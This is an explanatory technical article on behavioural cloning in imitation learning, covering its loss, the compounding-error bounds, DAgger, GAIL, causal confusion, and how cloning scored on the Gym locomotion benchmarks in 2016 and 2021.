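# Behavioural cloning as a baseline, and what it reveals about imitation learning benchmarks

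## What behavioural cloning is and why studies compare against it

Behavioural cloning is a machine learning method in which a program learns a task by predicting what a demonstrator did in each situation. The demonstrator is a person or another program that already does the task. Each demonstration is a recording that pairs what the demonstrator saw at each moment with what the demonstrator then did. Training adjusts the program, usually a neural network, until its predictions fit the recordings. The program then performs the task by carrying out its own predictions. It isn't told the goal of the task and doesn't practise the task beforehand.

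Imitation learning is the general term for methods that learn from demonstrations. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, call behavioural cloning the simplest of these methods. Because it is simple, researchers with a new method often report a cloned policy's score next to their method's.

### The vocabulary, with a car as the example

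When a car learns to drive itself, the program controlling it is called the agent. At each moment, the agent receives an observation, such as the current camera image, and chooses an action, such as braking. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the observation. Most policies assign probabilities to actions. With a red light ahead, for example, a policy might assign 0.7 to braking, 0.2 to holding speed and 0.1 to accelerating. An episode is one run from the start until the car finishes or crashes.

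A reward is a number given at each step that measures how well the task is going. A designer might give a car one point per metre of road and subtract 100 for a collision. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, so a car that covers 400 metres and then hits a tree has a return of 300. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with a high return.

Somebody has to write that reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, give the example of how firmly to grip a wet cup. A person can demonstrate the right grip without being able to write a formula for it. The demonstrator is usually called an "expert", but Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, prefer "teacher" because a demonstrator need not be an expert.

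### The cloning loss

Training needs a number that says how badly the policy currently predicts the expert. For N recorded pairs of observation o and action a, that number is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$$

Here π(a | o) is the probability the policy gives to action a given observation o, θ is the network's weights, and the logarithm is natural. The loss is zero only if the policy gives probability 1 to every action the expert took.

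Suppose the expert brakes at the red light and the policy gives braking a probability of 0.7. The loss on that pair is −log 0.7, or about 0.36. The light then turns green and the expert accelerates, which the policy gave a probability of only 0.2. The loss on this second pair is 1.61, and the average over the two pairs is 0.98.

A typical network produces a raw score for each action, exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum to get probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a score is the predicted probability, with one subtracted if the expert took that action. For the first pair, the slopes are −0.3 for braking, 0.2 for holding speed and 0.1 for accelerating. A training step of size one against the slope raises the braking score by 0.3 and lowers the other two by 0.2 and 0.1. This raises the probability of braking to 0.79 and reduces the loss on the pair to 0.24. Real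 training changes the weights behind the scores, in smaller steps and over many pairs at once. Where the action is a quantity such as a steering angle, the loss is often the squared distance between the predicted angle and the expert's.

This formula doesn't include anything that happens after the action. A slight steering error can give the car a view of the road that the expert never had, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. This is called compounding error, and it means that a low loss doesn't prove the policy drives well. Kanervisto and colleagues cloned human video game players and found that the training loss kept falling long after the game scores had stopped improving much. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared many versions of their cloned robot policies and found no significant correlation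 between the loss on held-out demonstrations and success on the real robot. The distance between predicted and demonstrated actions was a better guide, but it didn't reliably predict success rates either, so researchers have to run a cloned policy to find out how good it is.

Training a cloned agent, however, takes few resources. Cloning needs no reward, no simulator and no further access to the expert once the recordings exist, and a single training run is enough. For six modern video games, Kanervisto and colleagues had two people play for thirty minutes each, which gave about 72,000 frames per game, whereas reinforcement learning agents for complex games may need thousands of years of game time. The results were modest. They also used public recordings of older Atari games, where the cloned agents passed 20% of the human score in three games, stayed under 5% in *Ms. Pac-Man* and did worse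 than random button-pressing in *Video Pinball*.

### From ALVINN to the robot models of 2026

Gavenski and colleagues trace behavioural cloning to Dean Pomerleau's work at Carnegie Mellon University. In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1989) described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van. The network took in a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser image from a laser range finder. Its 45 output units represented turns from sharp left to sharp right. After training, it steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second.

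This first ALVINN learned from 1,200 artificial pictures of roads, and the program that drew them also supplied the correct turn for each. Later accounts can leave the impression that it learned from a human driver, but at that point Pomerleau only hoped to train the network while a person drove.

Two years later, Pomerleau reported in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that a network could learn a road in about five minutes while a person drove along it at 4 miles per hour, and could then drive at up to 20, the van's top speed. He recognised that because a good driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contain no examples of getting back there. He therefore used software to shift each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction for each shifted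 image. Even the founding example of cloning from a human thus needed training examples that no driver had demonstrated.

The method is now most prominent in robotics. Learning a policy from demonstrations is the dominant approach to robot control, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026). Allshire and colleagues released 3,553 hours of recordings of people remotely controlling two-armed robots in 195 tasks. They also used cloning to train models with billions of parameters on such data. The resulting policies can fold boxes and pull credit cards out of wallets.

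### The methods on the other side of the comparison

The most direct way to supply the missing recoveries is to go back to the expert. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) do this with DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. DAgger starts with ordinary cloning. Then the learner takes control, and the expert labels the right action for each situation it reaches. The next policy trains on the original data plus these labels, and after some rounds the data cover the learner's own mistakes. The method needs an expert who stays available and can judge the right action without being in control. Allshire and colleagues mention DAgger as a way to learn the more complex skills for which plain cloning falls short.

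Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer the expert's goal from the demonstrations, without further input from the expert. It searches for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour scores higher than any other, and a policy is then trained on that reward. If the demonstrations show drivers stopping at red lights, the inferred reward might penalise running them, which would also be useful on streets that no demonstration covers. Many versions need a lot of computation because each new guess at the reward requires another round of reinforcement learning.

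Adversarial imitation trains a policy against a classifier. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced the standard example, GAIL, in which the classifier learns to tell the learner's observation-action pairs from the expert's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a pair came from the learner, and the policy trains by reinforcement learning to minimise log D. This value is −0.11 for a pair that looks like the learner's (D = 0.9) and −2.30 for one that looks like the expert's (D = 0.1). Training alternates between the classifier and the policy until the classifier can no longer tell the two sets of pairs apart. Cloning trains the learner to match the expert's actions in situations the expert reached, and GAIL also trains it to reach those situations. To do this, the learner has to interact with the environment, and Ho and Ermon report that it needed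 about as much interaction as reinforcement learning had needed to produce their experts from the true reward.

Offline reinforcement learning, like cloning, works from stored recordings, but these include rewards, so the program can favour the better parts of a mixed collection and learn from failures as well as successes. A typical risk is that the program overestimates the value of an action that rarely occurs in the data, so some methods lower the estimated value of such actions. Gao and colleagues point out that more recorded failures may not reveal the successful move if the recordings never show it.

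Some behaviour is too hard for a person to demonstrate but easy enough to judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of one or two seconds each and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a total score such that the first clip wins with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

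If the reward model's scores total 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, it predicts that the person will choose the first clip 73% of the time. Its training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. Cloning uses the same kind of loss, with actions in place of judgements. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores.

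### Baselines, benchmarks and hidden rewards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A baseline is a method that researchers run on the benchmark to compare with another method. For instance, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used nine Atari games as the benchmark and an agent that only imitated as the baseline. Their method, which combined demonstrations with pairwise comparisons, beat the baseline in seven of the nine games. Without the baseline, a reader could not tell how much of the method's score would have been possible with demonstrations alone.

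Imitation learning is hard to score because it is meant for tasks for which nobody has a reward. Researchers commonly take a reinforcement learning task, hide its reward from the learner during training, and then use that reward to score the result. Ho and Ermon did this on nine simulated control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of tasks with rewards. They trained experts by reinforcement learning on the true reward, recorded them, and gave the imitators only the recordings. They then scored the imitators by the true reward, scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and the expert scores 1. For example, if random behaviour has a return of 20, the expert 400 and the learner 305, the learner's score is (305 − 20) / (400 − 20), or 0.75.

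Christiano and colleagues followed the same procedure for preferences. Their agents never saw the reward and learned only from people's choices between clips. With 700 choices, the agents did nearly as well on the simulated robot tasks as agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

The score is exact, takes almost no computation, and lets laboratories compare results when they use the same tasks and measures, although Gavenski and colleagues find that they often don't. But the procedure rests on assumptions that are worth checking each time, and two questions cover most of that checking.

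One question is whether the cloned policy is a fair baseline. "Behavioural cloning" refers to a training loss, and turning that loss into a working policy takes a great deal of engineering. Allshire and colleagues trained six cloned policies on the same 7,000 hours of robot data. The policies differed mainly in how the network processed images and passed them to the part that chooses actions. On the task of throwing plastic bottles into a bin, their full success rates ranged from 0% to 73.5%, so beating the worst of the six would be very weak evidence for a new method. The quality of the recordings also affects the baseline. People react to the screen with a short delay, so an action can be stored with the wrong image, and training on such pairs weakens the cloned policy for reasons unrelated to cloning itself.

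The other question is whether the benchmark measures what the learner got from the human, or from the human's substitute. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) object in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that designers built these tasks to be hard for reinforcement learning, which does not make them good tests of learning from people. The task itself may reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies, and agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward or demonstrations, tend to reach high scores. Christiano and colleagues evidently had a similar worry, since they altered their robot tasks slightly so that the environment would not carry information about the goal. Where such information remains, a policy can earn points for behaviour that no demonstration taught it, and a gap between cloning and its rival may reflect how much the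 rival learned by practising in the environment, which cloning never does.

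## Why cloning is expected to fail, and when it does not

Cloning trains a policy on the states the expert reached. A state is the full situation at one moment, such as a car's position, speed and surrounding traffic. Once the policy takes control, its actions affect which states come next, and these may differ from the recorded ones. Researchers call this difference covariate shift. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a robot arm that learns air hockey from a person. The arm blocks a puck that arrives at a familiar angle and speed but can miss one that arrives at a new angle.

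How much harm covariate shift does depends on the task, and theorists have worked out on what.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the possible damage grows with the square of the task's length. A year later Ross and colleagues restated the result in the form that most papers quote. A task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Take a state at random from those the expert visits, and let ε be the probability that the policy chooses a different action there. Then

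$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where J is the expected total cost, π is the cloned policy and π* is the expert.

Until the policy makes a mistake, it is in states that the expert would also have reached, where its average chance of a mistake is ε per step. The chance of at least one mistake in T steps is therefore at most Tε. After a mistake, the policy may be in a state that the expert never visited, and ε does not measure its behaviour there. At worst, it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives the bound of T²ε.

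Suppose ε is 0.01 and T is 100. If any mistake puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the episode, at a cost of 1 per step, then the chance that it is in the ditch by step t is 1 − 0.99^t. The expected total cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1 - 0.99^t\right) \approx 37$$

If the car instead returns to the road after each mistake and loses only one step, the expected number of lost steps is 100 × 0.01, or 1. The policy has the same error rate on the expert's states in both cases, so we can't tell from its training loss which outcome to expect.

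The bound here is a cost of 100, the maximum possible for any policy. The quadratic growth is easier to see in shorter tasks. With the ditch, the expected cost is 0.53 over 10 steps and 1.97 over 20, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the cost.

Errors can also compound when the program can recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence, using each output to predict the next. When there are two possible outputs, one mistake puts the program on the wrong track until another mistake puts it back. With an error rate of 0.01, the program averages one mistake in 100 predictions if it is given the correct previous output each time. If it has to use its own previous output, their formula gives an average of about 29 mistakes in 100 predictions.

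### An expert who corrects the learner

DAgger, the method in which the expert labels the right action in states that the learner reaches, has a different bound:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

Here ε is the error rate in the states the *learner* visits, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

To prove this, Ross and colleagues imagine the learner acting for the first t steps and the expert acting for the rest. The total cost is the expert's at t = 0 and the learner's at t = T. Each time t rises by one, the learner's action replaces the expert's in a state the learner reached. If the actions agree, the cost stays the same. If they differ, which happens with average probability ε, the cost rises by at most u. There are T replacements, so the total rise is at most uTε.

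If the expert can recover from any mistake in about one step, u is about 1 and the expected extra cost over 100 steps is about 1. If the expert can't recover either, as in a ditch, u can be close to T, and the bound is no better than the one for cloning. DAgger therefore has an advantage in tasks where the expert could repair a mistake but the recordings don't show how. For example, a human driver who drifts onto the verge steers back, but a cloned policy trained only on driving in the middle of the road may stay there as it would in a ditch, at an expected cost of 37.

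The two bounds use different values of ε, even for the same network. A DAgger policy has to be right in a wider range of states, so its error rate may be higher than a clone's on the expert's states alone. DAgger's guarantee refers to the best policy the learner could have chosen for all the states gathered during training, and it requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT.

Later restatements obscure this difference. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) credits the quadratic bound to Ross and colleagues but measures ε on the learner's states. That version is true, because u can't exceed T, but the original theorem about cloning uses the policy's error on the expert's states, which a researcher can estimate from recordings alone.

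### Three regimes of difficulty

Few experts can label the learner's states on demand. Spencer and colleagues therefore ask when a learner can avoid quadratic error growth using only stored demonstrations, or demonstrations and a simulator. They assume unlimited data and sort tasks by whether the learner can represent the expert's policy and whether the demonstrations cover the states the learner will reach.

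In their "easy" regime the expert is realisable, meaning that some setting of the learner's network reproduces the expert's behaviour exactly. More data can then push ε to zero, which makes T²ε zero for a task of any length. Cloning therefore suffices, given a lot of data and a large enough network.

In the "Goldilocks" regime the expert is not realisable. The network may be too small, or the expert may have seen something that the learner can't, so some error remains however much data there is. But the expert visits every state that the learner will reach, at least occasionally. Let C be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. If the expert is on the verge in one step out of 1,000 and the learner in one out of 200, the ratio for that state is 5. Cloning then satisfies

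$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \min(TCu\varepsilon,\; T^2\varepsilon)$$

The factor C appears because an error in a rarely recorded state barely affects the training loss but can matter up to C times as much when the learner is in control. With ε = 0.01, T = 100, u = 1 and C = 5, the bound is 5. It reaches 100 at C = 100, and for larger C the older quadratic bound is tighter.

A simulator can remove C from this bound. Spencer and colleagues propose a family of methods called ALICE. The simplest runs the current policy in the simulator and estimates, for each demonstrated state, the ratio of how often the learner visits it to how often the expert did. It weights the demonstrations by these ratios, retrains the policy and repeats, with no further input from the expert. The learner's performance then falls short of the expert's by at most Tu(ε + γ), where ε is the reweighted error and γ is the error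 in the estimated ratios. The ratios are hard to estimate, and in practice Spencer and colleagues often have to soften them so that a few very large values don't dominate.

In the "hard" regime, the learner can't represent the expert and also reaches states that the expert never visits. The ratio is infinite, and reweighting the demonstrations can't help because none of them cover those states. The learner needs new labels from the expert, as in DAgger. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many real applications belong to the Goldilocks regime.

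### The policy that copies its own last action

Covariate shift is especially severe when the learner's input includes its previous action. Suppose a car's controller makes ten decisions per second and a human driver switches between the pedals every five seconds. A policy that always repeats the previous action would match the driver in 49 of every 50 steps, an error rate of 0.02, but on the road it would never respond to anything. Spencer and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a car mistakenly brakes as it approaches a yellow light. Because braking at one step predicted braking at the next in the recordings, the car continues to brake.

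*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls a policy's tendency to repeat the previous action the copycat problem. The previous action doesn't have to be an input, because a policy can often infer it from a series of past images or, in driving, from the car's speed. A policy that sees the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and then it never starts moving again.

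De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, attribute the failure to policies confusing cause and effect. In their example, a dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. A policy that sees the same image with the dashboard covered drives better, despite having less information, because it has to attend to the road.

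They tested this on several standard tasks, including the Atari game *Pong* and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained two sets of policies on the same demonstrations and included the previous action in the inputs of only one set. Both sets predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The policies without the previous action approached the expert's return as the number of demonstrations grew. Those with it needed many more demonstrations or failed completely, and in *Pong* they played worse despite a lower loss on held-out demonstrations.

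De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues on driving in a realistic video game. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the recorded driving better than one without it. But when it drove, it had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4) and needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3).

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" proposes identifying which inputs influence the expert. The method trains one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then tests the subsets by asking the expert about selected states or by running the policies and comparing their returns. Although n inputs have 2^n subsets, the search needs far fewer expert answers than DAgger. It still requires access to an expert or a reward, which plain cloning doesn't have.

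Spencer and colleagues accept that cloning fails in these experiments but reject the causal explanation. In causal inference, a confounder is a hidden common cause that makes two things vary together, but the supposed confounder here is the previous state and action, which are both in the recordings. Because every relevant variable is visible, cloning would learn the right policy if it had enough data and the recordings covered all the relevant situations. They therefore blame limited data or an inadequate network. Either one leaves some error, which then concentrates in the states where feedback makes it worst. They also report that stronger training gave reasonable results on tasks where de Haan and colleagues had found that cloning performed poorly.

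Their explanation seems the better one for these benchmark tasks. The recordings include the moments when the expert changes action, which distinguish driving from copying the previous action. In the pedal example, only one step in 50 is such a moment, so these steps have little weight in the average loss. Spencer and colleagues agree that a hidden cause would be different. If the driver brakes because of a siren that no microphone recorded, more recordings of the same kind won't help.

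Copying can also persist, however much data is available, when the recordings contain no such separating moments. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a robot controller in which part of the training target can be reproduced exactly by copying an input, so the shortcut is an exact solution of the imitation problem. The paper concludes that the problem, under either name, remains unsolved because each known instance has required either its own fix or querying an expert during operation.

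### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes ε as given. Newer theoretical results on how small ε becomes when a learner trains on n demonstrations are much more favourable to cloning. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) describes a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra about cloning with log loss, the average negative log-probability.

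The probability of a whole recorded episode is a product. It multiplies the probabilities of the expert's actions by the probabilities of the environment's responses. The responses don't depend on the learner's policy, so minimising log loss on individual actions also finds the policy that makes the complete episodes most probable. Foster, Block and Misra therefore compare whole episodes, where the older analysis counts errors one step at a time. If the expert always takes the same action in the same state, the gap in expected return is at most of the order of

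$$R \cdot \frac{\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where R is the largest possible return and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. If the expert acts partly at random, the fraction is replaced by its square root, which shrinks more slowly as data accumulate.

For a learner with a million possible policies, log|Π| is about 13.8. With 1,000 demonstrations, the gap is on the order of 1.4% of the largest possible return for a deterministic expert and 12% for a stochastic one. These percentages are the same whether the task lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

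This is consistent with the quadratic bound. A demonstration of a longer task contains more examples, so the error rate per step falls roughly as 1/(nT). Substituting this into T²ε gives roughly T/n, which is linear in T. The remaining factor of T is there only because a longer task can have a larger total cost, and it disappears when the gap is expressed as a share of the maximum total cost.

However, the result requires a realisable expert, demonstrations that are independent complete episodes, and a finite set of policies, although theorists can often replace a continuous set with a finite approximation. The result can also still depend on the length of the task through log|Π|, because a learner that fits a separate rule for every time step has far more policies to choose from in a long task than in a short one. This does not happen with a network that uses the same weights at every step.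 Cao and Xie note that Rajaraman and colleagues had already proved that growth of T²/n can be unavoidable in problems small enough to write the policy as a table.

### Continuous actions bring the problem back

Both analyses count a prediction as correct only if it matches the expert's action exactly. This suits discrete actions, such as choosing a pedal, better than continuous ones, such as setting a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can predict a smoothly varying action to within an average error of 1/n after n examples and still almost never match it exactly. Under the exact-match definition, ε is then 1, and the quadratic bound gives no useful information.

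Simchowitz and colleagues prove that very small steering errors can do harm even in a system that naturally settles down after a disturbance. They construct tasks in which the system is stable both by itself and under the expert's control, and in which the learner's prediction error on the expert's states is small. For any learner that produces a smooth policy of a simple kind, at least one of these tasks multiplies that error by a factor of order 1.05^T over T steps, up to a ceiling. 1.05^T is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

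The construction uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. Each has two coordinates, and the expert's recordings near the resting point show movement in only one of them. Both systems settle without control, but the first does so only because of how its coordinates act on each other. The expert's demonstrated actions cancel the second coordinate's effect on the first. A policy that imitates them removes the first system's natural stability, so it has to correct errors in the first coordinate itself. Any correction strong enough to do that makes the second system unstable, and the recordings don't show which system the policy is controlling.

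With one choice of constants, each step multiplies an error in the first coordinate by 1.4 + a in the first system and by −0.9 + a in the second, where a is the strength of the learner's correction. Setting a to −1.4 removes the error in the first system but multiplies it by −2.3 in the second. The best compromise, a = −0.25, still increases the size of the error by 15% per step in both systems.

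The same limit applies whatever method the learner uses, including offline reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning without further practice. But the proof covers only policies that respond smoothly to the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. Policies that use the past, jump abruptly or vary their randomness with the state can avoid the limit in this construction. In simulations of the construction, ordinary cloning got worse at the task while its loss on held-out data improved. Random actions did better than every learned policy because they didn't disrupt the system's natural stability.

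Better data or knowledge of the system can also keep errors from compounding. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert steers the system back to its path and the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, for instance because small random disturbances pushed the expert off course during recording. Their argument for exponential growth also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. Mehta and colleagues use such knowledge in their air-hockey robot, adding a term to the cloning loss that penalises a policy if small deviations from the demonstrated states would grow. For systems that are unstable without control, however, Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which errors grow as 2^T for every method that learns only from recordings.

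Cao and Xie (2026) narrow the conditions further. They study policies that sort continuous actions into a finite set of bins, so that log loss applies again. More demonstrations don't remove the rounding error, but they prove that its effect grows only polynomially with the length of the task if the system is stable and the policy is smooth in a strict sense. Nearby states must lead to nearly the same probabilities over the binned actions, not just to similar actions.

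In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) analyse policies that predict a short sequence of actions at once, called an action chunk, and then carry it out. In their setting, the worst-case error growth over T steps is 2^T for a policy that uses a new observation at every step. With chunks of k steps, it falls to (k + 1)^(T/k), provided that the policy predicts the whole chunk accurately. Over 20 steps, the worst case is about a million without chunking and 121 with chunks of ten steps. The same bound holds for a policy that acts at each step on an observation from k steps earlier, which suggests that chunking helps because the policy relies on earlier states, where less error has accumulated.

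These are worst cases, and measured effects are often smaller. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) varied the number of demonstrations and found that compounding error strongly affected the results only with the smallest set of 100. Whether the expert acted on the current state alone mattered more. The controller that turns a policy's target positions into forces also matters. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) finds that stiff, lightly damped controllers amplify prediction errors the most, so a policy with a lower validation loss may fail more often than one with a higher loss and a controller that amplifies errors less.

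### What a benchmark must contain to show the weakness

According to this theory, a benchmark exposes cloning's weakness only if the cloned policy can make mistakes, those mistakes hurt its performance, and the training data doesn't include them. Each condition corresponds to a quantity in the bounds, and a designer who accidentally violates any one of them will hide the weakness.

Cloning should do well, even over long episodes, on a benchmark that provides many demonstrations from an expert that is itself a neural network with the same inputs as the learner. Such a benchmark comes close to the realisable case. If the expert has information that the learner lacks, or if there are few demonstrations, ε stays above zero and the learner can make mistakes.

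A wrong action does a lot of harm when it affects many later steps. A task where the agent can drift back to familiar states resembles the example with a cost of 1, while a task where it falls over and can't get up resembles the one with a cost of 37. But if even the expert couldn't recover, DAgger has no advantage over cloning. A benchmark can therefore distinguish the two methods only if it includes mistakes that the expert can recover from but the clone can't.

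Recordings of an expert who never makes mistakes contain no examples of recovering from them, which makes C large or infinite. Disturbing the expert during recording lowers C, as does shifting the camera images sideways, which Pomerleau did to give ALVINN examples of a car away from the middle of the road. Cloning can therefore succeed on one benchmark and fail on another with the same task and reward if their designers recorded the demonstrations differently.

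Spencer and colleagues want benchmarks to offer adjustable difficulty and to report how often the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner reaches. They also argue that the scale for imitation scores should run from carefully tuned cloning to DAgger, rather than from random behaviour to the expert as usual, because the gap between cloning and DAgger is the improvement that better use of the same demonstrations might achieve. On the standard control tasks they examined, cloning did almost as well as DAgger.

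## Gym locomotion tasks, where cloning looked weak and then strong

Researchers commonly test imitation learning on simulated robots that must walk, hop or run. In a 2016 experiment, cloning needed far more demonstrations than a newly proposed method on most of these tasks. In a 2021 experiment, the same cloning method, with different data and training, came close to the expert on nearly all the tasks the researchers tried.

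The robots belong to OpenAI Gym, which Brockman, Cheung and colleagues describe in *OpenAI Gym* (2016) as a toolkit for reinforcement learning research. All its tasks share one interface and carry version numbers, so that results stay comparable when the software changes. The locomotion tasks run in MuJoCo, a simulator that computes how joints move and how feet push against the ground. Hopper has one leg and three motors, Walker has two legs and six motors, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner with six motors, Ant has four legs and eight motors, and Humanoid has 17 motors. At each step the policy receives a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, 11 for Hopper and 376 for Humanoid, and sets a force for every motor. The usual aim, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), is a gait that moves the robot as fast as possible.

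The Gym documentation defines Hopper's reward at each step as its forward speed plus a fixed bonus for staying upright, minus 0.001 times the sum of the squared motor commands. With a bonus of 1, a robot that hops forward at 2.5 metres per second earns about 3.5 points per step, or about 3,500 over a full episode of 1,000 steps, which lasts eight seconds.

### How the 2016 experiment treated cloning

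Ho and Ermon used these tasks to introduce GAIL, their adversarial method. Gavenski and colleagues rank the GAIL paper among the field's most influential and list several later methods that adopted its setting.

Ho and Ermon kept about 50 observation-action pairs from each expert demonstration, roughly one step in 20 of a full episode. Their smallest locomotion dataset had four demonstrations, or about 200 pairs. For cloning, they held out 30% of these pairs for validation, which left about 140 for training. They trained a policy network with two hidden layers of 100 units each until its error on the held-out pairs stopped falling.

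GAIL trained a network of the same size on the same demonstrations, but it also collected its own state-action pairs by acting in the environment. It collected 50,000 pairs in each of 500 rounds, or 25 million per locomotion task, except on Humanoid, where it collected 75 million. Thinning the demonstrations therefore probably hurts cloning more, because cloning has no other source of examples. GAIL's classifier needs only a sample of the expert's behaviour, since the learner can find the steps in between by trial and error.

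With four demonstrations, the cloned Hopper scored 51, against 3,571 for the expert and 3,614 for GAIL. Cloning rose to 1,026 with 11 demonstrations, 1,949 with 18 and 3,384 with 25. On Humanoid it reached 59% of the expert's return with 240 demonstrations, while GAIL matched the expert with 80. Cloning beat GAIL on Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. With four demonstrations, the cloned arm scored −11 and GAIL's scored −67, which is worse than the −43 from random movements.

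Ho and Ermon reported that cloning performed satisfactorily on Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant once it had enough data.

### The 2021 re-examination

Spencer and colleagues returned to the tasks with 25 demonstrations per task. They trained new experts by reinforcement learning, for 3 million steps each on the MuJoCo robots, and cloned them with a larger network that had two hidden layers of 512 units. They trained this network for 20 million optimisation steps and averaged the scores over seven runs.

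The cloned policies scored 3,258 on Hopper (the expert scored 3,554), 5,349 on Walker (5,496), 4,605 on HalfCheetah (4,487) and 3,353 on Ant (4,186). The paper's appendix gives a second pair of HalfCheetah scores, in which the clone is slightly below the expert, at 4,388 against 4,515. On Reacher, cloning scored −4.9 and the expert −4.4. Cloning also did well on three simpler tasks, earning the full 500 points for balancing a pole in CartPole and coming within about 10% of the expert on Acrobot and MountainCar.

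Spencer and colleagues conclude that all these tasks belong to their easy regime, in which the learner can represent the expert exactly. They attribute the earlier weak results to poor optimisation and unsuitable networks. But network size can't fully explain those results, because Spencer and colleagues' CartPole policy earned the maximum score with a single hidden layer of 64 units, smaller than Ho and Ermon's network. In 2016, cloning had averaged 177 of 200 points on an earlier version of that task with ten thinned demonstrations. Longer training or more data must account for the difference, but the experiment can't separate the two because Spencer and colleagues do not state whether they thinned their recordings.

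The table gives the cloned policy's return as a share of the expert's in both experiments.

| Task | 2016, 4 demonstrations | 2016, 25 demonstrations | 2021, 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1% | 95% | 92% |
| Walker | under 1% | 24% | 97% |
| HalfCheetah | below zero | 83% | 103% |
| Ant | 38% | 77% | 80% |

With 25 demonstrations, cloning's scores hardly changed between the two experiments on Hopper and Ant, improved on HalfCheetah, and went from weak to strong only on Walker. In the 2016 experiment, cloning scored 5,947 on Walker with 11 demonstrations, but 1,264 with 18 and 1,599 with 25. More data should not make a policy that much worse. A couple of unlucky training runs may explain the low scores, since Ho and Ermon averaged over repeated runs only on Reacher and the three simpler tasks. Cloning's reputation for weakness on these robots thus rests mostly on the smaller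 datasets, which Spencer and colleagues did not test. They also did not report on Humanoid, where cloning had stayed far behind GAIL even with 240 demonstrations. Their claim that cloning solves the standard tasks holds for the tasks and amount of data they tested.

They also tried adding the previous action to the policy's input, which can lead a policy to repeat that action. The average score fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant, and barely changed on the other tasks. Scores on Walker and Ant varied widely, so the drops are weak evidence of harm, and there was no sign of the collapse that de Haan and colleagues had reported.

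### Complete recordings and equal tuning

Some of cloning's trouble with small datasets may come from the thinning. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2023) argue that thinning makes little practical sense, because collecting demonstrations is the expensive part of imitation learning and thinning discards most of each one. They add that thinned data differ from a small number of complete demonstrations. For example, 1,250 pairs spread over 25 episodes cover more situations than 1,250 consecutive pairs from one or two.

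They compared cloning with six other methods on complete recordings from D4RL, a public dataset. They tuned each method with 30 trials of different settings for each amount of data, then used ten training runs for the final scores. All methods except cloning also trained by attempting the task for a million steps. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results.

| Task | Cloning, 5 demonstrations | Cloning, 10 | Cloning, 25 | GAIL, 5 | GAIL, 25 |
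|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 701 | 1,139 | 3,272 | 3,518 | 3,468 |
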